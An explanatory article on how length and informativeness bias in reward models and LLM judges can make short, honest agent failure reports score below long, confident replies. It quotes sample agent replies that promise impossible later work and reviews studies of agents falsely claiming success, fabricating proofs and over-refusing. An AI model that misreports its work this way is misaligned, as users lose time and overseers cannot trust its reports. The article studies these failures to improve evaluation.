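# Length bias and the scoring of short, honest failure reports by AI evaluators

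## How are model answers scored, and which answers are being compared?

Companies that build AI models train and compare them by scoring their answers. Length bias is a change in score caused by an answer's length when its relevant quality stays the same. The bias could be especially harmful when an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a file reader or a web browser) fails at a task. A true report of the failure may need only a sentence or two. A reply that promises to do the work later can be long, friendly and detailed, so an evaluator that favours long answers may score it higher. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so the bias could teach models to stop admitting that they failed. That would happen only if several things are true, and each needs its own evidence.

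### Three kinds of evaluator

An evaluator is the person or system that scores an answer. Developers first used people as evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training methods, describes paid labellers who choose between two replies and users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Training can run through thousands or millions of batches of answers, far more than people can read, so developers train a reward model to score answers in place of the raters. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of the next word. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with the rater's choice marked in each pair.

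The third kind of evaluator is a large language model (LLM) judge. The developer gives an existing model instructions for judging, along with the request and the answers, and asks it for a verdict. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for training on preferences now come from a strong model that picks winners and losers among other models' answers. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can therefore pick up the judge's tendencies.

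The judge's instructions are in tension because they require it to reward detail without rewarding the extra words that detail takes. A widely copied judge prompt that Lambert reprints tells the judge to consider "depth, creativity, and level of detail", and a few lines later instructs, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar judge prompt to produce training rewards. The prompt lists completeness among the things to compare and ends the list with a warning against length bias and position bias (preferring an answer because of where it appears).

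### Rating one answer or comparing two

An evaluator can rate an answer by itself or pick the better of two, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call pointwise and pairwise scoring in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. On a typical pointwise scale, given by Lambert, a 5 is for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 is for an answer that is "incorrect or unhelpful". An admission of failure is hard to place on this scale because it is correct but, taken alone, not much help. A rater could give it a 1, and a false answer could then score no lower.

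Comparison avoids that problem, but as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to look better than the alternative, so it may still be wrong. When the agent has failed and neither reply contains the work, the rater still picks a winner, and the reward model is trained on that choice. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard the strength and keep only the winner.

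LLM judges seem to be better at comparing than at rating. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of a lander's attempts to touch down. The stronger judge, rating each description alone, gave 274 of them a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs formed from those ratings were ties. When the same judge ranked the descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Ratings that bunch up like this can hide a slight preference between two replies, which a direct comparison will reveal, whether or not the preference is a good one.

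Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that answer X beats answer Y:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of X − score of Y

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If two answers have equal scores, each should win 50% of comparisons. If the scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scored answer should win about 55%. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under its scores. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100, for reasons the data doesn't record, a reward model that fits their choices will score the longer one about 0.2 higher.

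This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score does not change its predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. An honest failure report's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reply's score.

### What the scores decide

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers and a reward model scores them. Each update makes answers that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable, so even a small difference in score can add up over many updates.

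A developer can also leave the model unchanged, draw several answers to one request and show the user only the one with the highest score, however small its lead. This is called best-of-N sampling, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In rejection sampling, the developer instead keeps the top-scoring answers as training data and discards the rest. Successful versions of this method have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per request, which gives a biased evaluator many answers to choose from.

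Public rankings also rely on scores. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie, and one for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes and extends it to control for style. Arena no longer relies only on votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a ranking of agents, opened in June 2026, that uses behavioural signals such as retries and file downloads. It also records an Alignment Index from October that counts "deceptive completion" among an agent's failures. Arena updated its definitions of the agent signals on 18 November.

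### Forty invoices and four replies

Suppose a user gives an agent 40 invoices and asks for a spreadsheet of their contents. The agent cannot open any of the files. It runs only when the user sends a message, and it has no tool for scheduling work. It might send any of four replies.

Reply A is a plain admission of 20 words:

> I could not open any of the 40 invoices, so I have not made the spreadsheet. This task has failed.

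Reply B runs to about 160 words:

> Thanks so much for sending these over! Getting 40 invoices into one clear spreadsheet is a great idea, and it will make your month-end so much easier. I'm going to work through the whole set carefully and have the finished spreadsheet ready for you tomorrow morning. Each invoice will get its own row, with columns for the supplier, invoice number, issue date, due date, net amount, tax and total. I'll also add a summary tab that groups spending by supplier, so you can see at a glance where the money is going, and I'll highlight any invoice that is overdue or looks like a duplicate. I know how tedious this kind of paperwork can be, so please leave it with me and enjoy the rest of your day. If you would like an extra column, such as a project code or a payment status, just let me know and I'll gladly include it. I'm looking forward to sharing the result with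 you tomorrow!

Reply D (for "detailed") is about as long as B and opens with the same sentence as A:

> I have not made the spreadsheet because I could not open any of the 40 invoices. They are all password-locked PDFs, and the messages in this conversation do not include a password. I tried the standard PDF reader on every file, then a text extractor, then converting the first five to images, and each attempt stopped at the password prompt. I have not changed or deleted anything, and I have no figures from the invoices. If you send the password here, I can start straight away. If the invoices came from an accounting program, you could export the invoice list from it as a CSV file. If neither is possible, you could ask the supplier for unlocked copies, or print the files to new PDFs on a computer where they already open. With one unlocked invoice, I could check the layout before you prepare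 the other 39.

Reply S (for "short") makes B's promise in 20 words:

> Thanks for sending these! I'll work through all 40 invoices and have the finished spreadsheet ready for you tomorrow morning.

| | About 20 words | About 160 words |
|---|---|---|
| Honest about the failure | A | D |
| Promises work that will not happen | S | B |

B and S are deferring replies, which put the work off instead of doing it or saying that it failed. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise in them an empty commitment, meaning a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. Unlike an ordinary broken promise, it is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it, because the agent will not be running tomorrow morning unless the user happens to write. D also speaks of future work ("send it here and I can start"), but *Empty Commitments*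 distinguishes such offers from empty commitments because they depend on the user's next message, when the agent does run.

None of the four replies claims that the spreadsheet exists. That would be a false success as Advani (2026) defines it in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where the agent says it finished the task but the record shows that it didn't. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Advani studied agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that gives a run 1 point if the final state of the database is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an honest failure and a false success both get 0. On the invoice task, an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent solved the task, would also give A, B, D and S all zero. Any preference among them has to come from an evaluator that reads what the agent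 wrote.

### Useful detail and length bias

A should not score below B. Neither contains a spreadsheet, but a user who reads A knows this and can look for the password today or type in the figures by hand. With B, the user waits until tomorrow for a spreadsheet that never arrives and loses a day. B is more pleasant to read, and tone deserves some credit, but it seems unlikely to make up for the lost day. The list of columns might be useful to someone who had asked for a design, but this user asked for the contents of 40 invoices. This comparison assumes that the agent could not open the files. If it gave up on files it could have read, A is an over-refusal and deserves a low score.

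A may well deserve a lower score than D. Both are true, but D also gives the cause, saves the user from repeating the same attempts, and suggests ways around the problem. An evaluator that prefers D is responding to this added help, which takes more words to provide.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) similarly splits the quality that an evaluator sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, prompts for detailed answers raised the win rate and prompts for concise ones lowered it. Pasting the same answer three times, which added length but no information, also lowered the win rate, so GPT-4 was not simply rewarding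 length. On this account, D's advantage over A is legitimate because the two are equally desirable and D carries more information.

B is a harder case for the scheme because Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the request. A description of a spreadsheet that will never exist can be as unpredictable as a true account of a password prompt. They also assume that the two parts of quality add together, so in an evaluator that worked this way, B's details could make up for its central false promise. A fair preference for detail would have to count only what is true and what the user can act on, and by that standard B's extra 140 words add almost nothing. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) also grant that rewarding length can be legitimate where it brings information, but the reward models they examined tracked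 length and gave too little weight to other features.

A win for B over A is therefore ambiguous, because the two differ in both length and honesty. Comparing A with S varies honesty while keeping length at 20 words, and comparing D with B does the same at about 160 words. If S also beats A, the evaluator must be responding to the promise or the friendly tone that comes with it, not to length. Comparing B with S is closer to a test of length, since both make the same empty promise, but B is also warmer and more specific. The cleanest test would be to pad A to 160 words without adding any facts or options, so that any rise in its score would be due to length bias.

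## Do evaluators still favour longer answers?

LLM judges favoured longer answers in 2023. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff recount in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) that Zheng and colleagues listed this preference among three biases of LLM judges that year, and that Saito and colleagues found it stronger in judges than in people. As of late 2026, whether evaluators favour longer answers depends on the judge and on what the extra words contain. The newest judges tend to mark an answer down for filler. Most of the evidence is on judges from 2024 and 2025, which still often prefer the longer answer when the extra words look like information, in some cases even when that information is false.

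### Padding without new content

The test suggested above for reply A, which pads it without adding facts, already exists for answers to ordinary questions. Lukassen and colleagues took it from CALM, a public set of bias tests for judges. This part of CALM has 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers that reach the right result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one of the two, and the judge compared the pair again. Every judge had instructions to ignore length.

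CALM pads only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding passes that test easily, because it had already rejected that answer without the padding. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer, and all five of their LLM judges from 2026 then showed a bias against padding: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted a judge as biased if it reacted wrongly at least 5 times in 100, on top of the changes that come from sending the same prompt twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge they tested, rewarded padding instead.

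Some of those wrong reactions may be fair. The two answers originally differed only in clarity and coherence, and filler makes an answer harder to follow, so the padded one may have become the worse of the two. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites may have changed more than intended. Either way, these judges would probably score a padded version of reply A below the original.

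Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, ran the original CALM tests on six other recent judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of Gemma 4. On average the judges kept their verdict at least 82% of the time when the worse answer was padded. This shows that padding rarely rescues a worse answer, but because of the blind spot in CALM's design, the judges could still dislike padding. Emotional tone and invented citations had more effect, with the judges keeping their verdicts only 72% and 71% of the time. When an emotional rewrite changed a verdict, it counted against the rewritten answer in 97% of cases. One of CALM's four tones is cheerful, so the warmth of reply B might hurt it with these judges. But a cheerful solution to a maths problem is odder than a cheerful note to a customer, so the result may not apply to reply B.

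Results for slightly older judges differed by model family. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one expanded the shorter to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. A judge's score is the share of pairs where it picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, at +0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured the longer answers, with scores of +0.40 and +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to zero and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Llama's score is a margin of 22 pairs, while Claude's is a margin of six in the other direction, which is weak evidence that it favours shorter answers. A small part of the positive scores may also reflect better answers rather than bias, because it is hard to nearly triple an answer's length without adding something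 that some reader would want.

Soumik also cut 25 answers short to test whether judges that dislike filler would prefer an incomplete answer. Each of the five judges picked the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

Reward models have changed in a similar way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write solutions until they had a correct one and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model make the correct solution more verbose, which raised its average length to 477 words. They checked whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the short version and then the long one. Both versions are equally correct, so a reward model that is not biased by length should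 succeed equally often with each.

None of the five models did. The oldest, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length but usually picked the correct one when it was much longer, so it seems to have been rewarding length. Several newer models, including some near the top of a public ranking of reward models, were worse at picking the correct solution in its long form, and so sometimes preferred a shorter wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect and create a bias against longer answers.

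An overcorrected reward model would help reply A against reply B, though for a bad reason. It would also penalise reply D, the most useful of the four, for its length.

### When the extra words look like information

Reply B's extra words are not filler in the sense of these tests. They name columns, a summary tab and a delivery time. Hu and colleagues offer an explanation of why words like these can win where padding loses. Their split of quality into desirability and information mass starts from this assumption:

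Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Q is the quality that a given evaluator sees in answer z to request x. D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer, whatever its length. H is information mass. A model's win rate is the share of requests on which its answer has a higher Q than a fixed reference model's answer.

Hu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models by win rate. GPT-4 wrote the answers, served as the reference model and judged the results, so its unaltered answers had a win rate of 50% by construction. In the first experiment, they kept the information mass roughly constant and used prompts to change the desirability. Biased, self-contradictory, illogical or toxic answers had win rates well below 50%. So did answers stuffed with broad, unrelated detail, which fits the tendency of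 newer judges to penalise padding. Prompts for relevant and logical answers raised the win rate.

The second experiment, the comparison of detailed and concise answers described earlier, varied only the amount of information. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the information it adds. They then wrote a single prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70% and GPT-3.5's from 15% to 30%. Part of that gain probably reflects better answers, but if one prompt can double a model's win rate, the benchmark is measuring the style of the answer as well as the model's ability.

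The weak point is the assumption that the two parts can be added together. Each experiment changed one part while holding the other steady, or nearly so, and together they show that both parts matter. They don't show how much information it takes to make up for a falsehood, and the choice between A and B depends on that amount.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the two parts conflict. The judges are vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and they pick the better of two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the name is not visible in the picture. The other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly,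 correctly replies that the picture does not show the name.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative the more it adds to a minimal reply through explanations, facts, context or examples. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture, then sorted the pairs by whether the human raters had preferred that answer. The bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the raters preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 85.3% of the first group and only 26.3% of the second, which is worse than chance, giving a bias of 59.0 points.

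They measured length bias in the same way, by sorting pairs according to whether the raters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. For GPT-4o it was 32.9 points, a little over half the informativeness bias. Informative answers do tend to be longer, so Zou and colleagues repeated the first measurement on pairs of nearly equal length:

| Judge | Informativeness bias, all pairs | Informativeness bias, pairs of similar length |
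|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Between three-fifths and five-sixths of the bias remained. Much of what looks like a preference for length on this benchmark is therefore a preference for detail, and equalising the lengths would not remove it. The GPT-4o row may be less reliable, because GPT-4o classified which answers were informative and was then tested on whether it favoured them, so its own criteria affected both steps. The other three judges don't have that problem, and their figures are similar in size.

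A judge would have to check the picture to find out which answer is true, just as it would have to check the agent's record in the case of the invoices. Removing the picture only lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 65.5%, so GPT-4o had been making little use of it. Across the judges, informativeness bias was higher without the picture, by up to 18.6 points. An evaluator that sees the agent's reply but not its record is in the same position as these judges without the picture.

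AI evaluators often seem able to recognise the better answer even when they don't choose it. In *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), 50 open-weight text judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, and still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length and position. The activations therefore held a good deal of information about which answer was better that the judges' verdicts didn't reflect.

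Zou and colleagues partly remedied the problem by having the judge check the answers first. The judge corrects both answers against the picture, merges the corrected versions into one text and compares the original answers with it. On pairs where the less informative answer should have won, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Judges compared with people

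People also choose the longer of two answers more often than not, and they may have good reason to. A fair measure of length bias on ordinary answers therefore has to show how much more often LLM judges choose the longer answer than people do. The best recent data on this come from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators and twelve LLM judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and the LLM judges saw every pair in both orders.

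On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. That gap corresponds very roughly to 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the same as the 55-in-100 preference in the earlier example.

Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. A judge that chose it less often isn't necessarily free of length bias, because choosing by position can produce the same result. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the strongest position bias of the twelve, picked whichever answer came first, in both orders, in 46% of its decisions. A judge that always did this would choose the longer answer exactly half the time across both orders. That is below the annotators' 60.2%, so the judge would appear biased against length even though its choices depended only on position.

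These judges are no longer current. The three that matched the annotators' verdicts best were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, all from 2025. Several of the others are small: GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini, and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. Developers do use small, cheap models as judges, so the result has some practical relevance, but it doesn't measure how GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would judge.

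The gap between judges and annotators depends on how much the two answers differ in length. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 points less often than the annotators when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Reply B is eight times as long as reply A, so that pair falls in the second group. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that content varied along with length in their pairs, so the 9.1 points can't be attributed to verbosity alone. The judges may have been responding to detail, as in the picture tests, or to details that the annotators found useless.

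Ties are more informative, because the annotators rated those answers equal. The PRIMEAPE judges call ties far less often than people do. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotators, the judges had picked a winner and the annotators had called a tie. When a judge has to find a difference between such answers, it may well use length or something that comes with length. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that every model it tested on recorded speech tended to prefer the longer of two replies that people had rated equal. This had little effect on the ranking of the systems under test. The ranking produced by the audio version of GPT-4o still correlated above 0.9 with the human one, partly because ties made up only about a fifth of the data.

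A bias that mostly affects close calls can do a lot of damage even if it barely changes a leaderboard. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, a new kind of cheap judge that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Across most of their tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Two replies that both lack the spreadsheet may well be a close call for an evaluator that looks mainly for the finished work, and a mild preference for length could then decide between them.

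There is less evidence about reward models and people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the two on answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time, using 100 questions from Chatbot Arena for length, jargon and structure. Reward models and people differed in their preference for the rewritten answers by more than 50 points for vagueness and for jargon, and by about 15 for structured formatting. The gap for length was substantial but smaller than for vagueness. These figures may be out of date for the newest reward models, given what Fein and colleagues found a year later.

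### Why no single figure holds

GPT-4o is the most common judge in this literature, and its results are inconsistent. On Soumik's expanded answers, it favoured the shorter version by a net two pairs out of 50, which is effectively no bias. On questions about pictures, it had a length bias of 32.9 points. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University published on 24 November 2026, also tested GPT-4o. Changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of held-out cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*.

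The last figure is a reversal rate, which counts every changed verdict, whether the change favoured the longer answer or the shorter one. It therefore measures how sensitive the judge is to length, but not which length it prefers. Chance explains little of it, since GPT-4o repeated its verdict at least 95% of the time when Lukassen and colleagues sent it the same prompt twice. Some of the reversals may be justified, because cutting an answer can remove something the user needed. GPT-4o could easily have a high reversal rate and no overall preference for long answers if it marks down padding in some cases and missing detail in others.

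The studies disagree partly because their tests change different things. Soumik keeps the content of each pair nearly fixed and measures whether the judge prefers the longer or shorter answer. Zou and colleagues let the content vary and compare the judge with people. *Auditing the Judge* edits one answer and counts how many verdicts change. The results are in different units, so averaging them would be meaningless.

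Long answers often have headings and lists, so a study that compares natural long answers with natural short ones may count some of the judges' preference for formatting as length bias. *Auditing the Judge* began with 1,830 cases in which people's verdicts and the models' were unanimously at odds, and used them to find features that might be misleading the judges. It then rewrote answers to add each feature and counted how many verdicts reversed. Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list changed 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's, more than adding a professional tone or technical jargon did. Soumik found that the two Gemini judges and Claude Sonnet 4 were influenced more by markdown formatting than by length. They preferred the formatted version of an identical text by margins of 0.68 to 0.76, while two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time.

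The bias towards longer answers also depends on what the evaluator is asked. In PRIMEAPE, the judges' preference for the longer answer exceeded the annotators' by 6.5 points when the question was which answer was more natural, but by only 1.4 points when it was which was more relevant, perhaps because relevance gives a judge something definite to check. An evaluator asked which reply is more pleasant and human-like may therefore be more likely to favour reply B than one asked which reply does what the user wanted.

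The excess in PRIMEAPE was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, slightly below zero in Yoruba, and −2.8 in Hindi. The Hindi result is partly due to the annotators, who chose longer answers especially often in that language and so left the judges less room to exceed them, and partly due to the three judges that most often failed to give a usable verdict. Without those judges, the excess is close to zero in both Hindi and Yoruba. Each language other than English also has only about 20 requests, and the English answers come from older models. These numbers describe seven small collections of answers and shouldn't be taken as facts about the languages.

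Human preferences are themselves an unreliable standard. Only one annotator labelled each PRIMEAPE pair before review, so it is unknown how often a second would have chosen differently. In the study by Casu and colleagues, five people compared the same 120 pairs and agreed only moderately, mostly because they differed on when to call a tie. A gap of four or five points between judges and people is small compared with such disagreement, but a consistent bias can still matter in training, where an evaluator scores many answers.

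For the invoices, we would need a figure from pairs in which one reply admits a failure and the other hides or postpones it. PRIMEAPE can't provide one because its annotation guidelines exclude refusals, which are probably the closest thing to an honest failure report in ordinary chat data. The CALM padding test can't either, because both answers in every pair are correct.

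## Does a short, honest report of failure score lower?

A short, honest report of failure usually does score lower. When an agent has failed, LLM judges tend to give it more credit if it claims success than if it admits the failure. People are also less satisfied with an admission than with an invented answer, even though they notice that the invented answer is less accurate than a true one. Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a large penalty remains after adjusting for it. No published study seems to have scored replies like A, B, D and S against each other, so the evidence comes from similar cases.

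Most agent benchmarks can't provide that evidence because they score planning, tool calls and the final answer, not whether the agent reported the outcome truthfully (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026).

### False successes and honest failures

Advani ran the most direct test, using 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks, by agents from eight model families. Advani labeled each run by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "unable to process" marked an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. In a sample of 200 labels, a human reader agreed with 91.5%.

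Five LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then read about 300 runs, split roughly evenly between false successes, honest failures and real successes. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. Advani combined the two into a failure score, which was 0.1 when a judge was 90% confident of success and 0.9 when it was 90% confident of failure.

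Advani compared the two kinds of failure using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen honest failure, with ties counting as half. A judge that rated both kinds equally likely to be failures would have an AUROC of 0.5. The values were between 0.18 and 0.30 for all 25 combinations of five judges and five prompts, so the judge rated the honest run as more likely to be a failure in roughly 70 to 82% of pairs.

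The judges correctly scored the honest failures as failures, but they wrongly accepted the false claims of success. If a developer used these scores as rewards, the honest runs would still receive lower rewards than the runs that falsely claimed success.

Advani also found that three of the judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B) gave runs with the vocabulary of failure average failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with the vocabulary of success. Part of this gap may be correct judgement, because the evaluation set included real successes, which use the same confident words, though Advani describes the gap as independent of the actual outcome. The AUROC comparison avoids this problem because every run in it failed. Removing explicit failure markers from the honest set barely changed either result. The AUROC then ranged from 0.14 to 0.32 and the gap from 0.25 to 0.36.

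Advani's explanation is that the judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished. Two further results support this. One comes from the harder task of telling false successes from real ones. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65 on that task with any prompt, even when Advani supplied the full task specification. Deleting the closing message improved four of the five judges, apparently because it had been misleading them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 0.576 to 0.640.

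The other result comes from a small rewriting test, the closest thing in the study to a controlled experiment. GPT-4o was told to rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success and to keep the length similar. The rest of each run stayed the same. In one example, an 18-word message saying a refund needed manual approval became a 20-word message saying the refund had gone through. Among the 45 runs with explicit failure markers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reversed their verdict on 11, or 24%. Since length hardly changed, the false claim or its tone must have caused most of these reversals. In the other 76%, the record of the run was enough to keep the verdict the same.

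The closing message can't be the whole explanation. One of the five prompts left it out, and another removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. The AUROC stayed at or below 0.30 with both, so the two groups of runs must differ in what the agents did as well as in what they wrote. An agent that hands the customer to a human probably leaves a visibly unfinished record, while an agent that changes the wrong booking leaves one that looks complete.

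Advani's category of honest failures is also broader than the honest failure reports in the invoice example. It includes apologies, transfers to a human and messages that end with "shall I proceed?", which may not admit any failure. One prompt told the judges to look for "errors, refusals, or hand-offs" before deciding. That instruction makes sense for finding failures, but it would count against an honest agent if the developer used the verdict as a reward.

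Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. Some agents end a run by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, and automatic tests check the real outcome. Three AI judges were given only the sequence of each agent's calls to the apps, for 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. Even without a closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still rated the honest failures as more failure-like, with an AUROC of 0.368. Its AUROC fell to 0.274 when the prompt included the task and an explanation that calls which only read data can't complete a task that requires a change. The same prompt lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.505 to 0.384 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.394 to 0.537.

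Advani concludes that the judges took longer and more complex sequences of calls as evidence of completion. That would be a length bias, although it concerns the agent's actions and not its reply. The explanation fits the hardest tasks, where false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, but not the easiest, where false successes averaged 23 and honest failures 37. Advani gives no separate figure for the effect of sequence length, so the explanation is better treated as a conjecture.

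All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) still describes judges that pass a failed run because the agent narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation. The paper argues that a false pass does more damage than a false fail, since it inflates reported success rates and leads developers to select worse agents.

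### When the evaluator can inspect the work

An agent's own account seems to matter much less when the judge can see the finished work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this with software patches that 21 agent configurations wrote for 100 issues. Each judge saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message, or the patch with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

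Among roughly 820 patches that failed their tests, adding the agent's own message changed the share the judge accepted by −1.47 percentage points for a Gemini model, −0.49 for GPT-5 mini and +0.61 for GPT-6 Sol. All three 95% intervals include zero, and the highest upper limit is 3.51 points. Swapping the real message for an unrelated one made no clear difference either. The message is therefore unlikely to have a large effect in this setting.

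The experiment used whatever messages the agents wrote, so it doesn't compare admissions of failure with false claims. It does suggest that a judge that can read the patch gives little weight to the agent's claims about it. The invoice replies, however, come without a spreadsheet, so an evaluator that sees only the reply can't check its claims against the work.

Seeing the work also helps only if the judge can check it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tests LLM judges on university-level mathematical proofs, and some of its problems ask for a proof of a false statement. The right response is to say that the statement is false and give a counterexample, much as reply A says that the agent could not do the work. Judges took marks off for this. In one case, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave 0.9 out of 1, explaining that the solver had dismissed part of the question.

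Several solvers invented algebraic facts to "prove" another false statement. Human graders gave these attempts 0, while nearly every frontier judge gave them 0.9. An honest report that the statement is false could therefore get the same mark as a fabricated proof. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often judges make this mistake.

In some evaluations, the scoring instructions rank an admission of ignorance below a flawed answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses WildBench, which scores answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric appears to place "I don't know" below a "fair" answer with minor hallucinations (invented facts). A judge with no bias of its own would still penalise the admission if it followed this rubric.

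### How people score an admission

The clearest experiment with people is in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026). They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers prepared in advance. Some answers were correct, some were hallucinations, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." It cited no policy or ethical concern, so it is closer to reply A than most refusals in the literature are.

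Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. In every group that saw refusals, correct answers scored highest, hallucinations second and refusals lowest. Refusals without an explanation averaged about 1.2. Overall, hallucinations scored roughly a point and a half above refusals. Participants also rated hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than correct answers on another five-point scale, so they weren't simply fooled by them.

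This result is worrying for anyone who trains a model on satisfaction ratings because, as Nahar and colleagues note, a system trained on such preferences may learn to guess when it is uncertain. But the participants were rating answers to general-knowledge questions that the researchers had chosen, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Someone who had waited a day for the invoice spreadsheet might rate reply B very differently the next morning.

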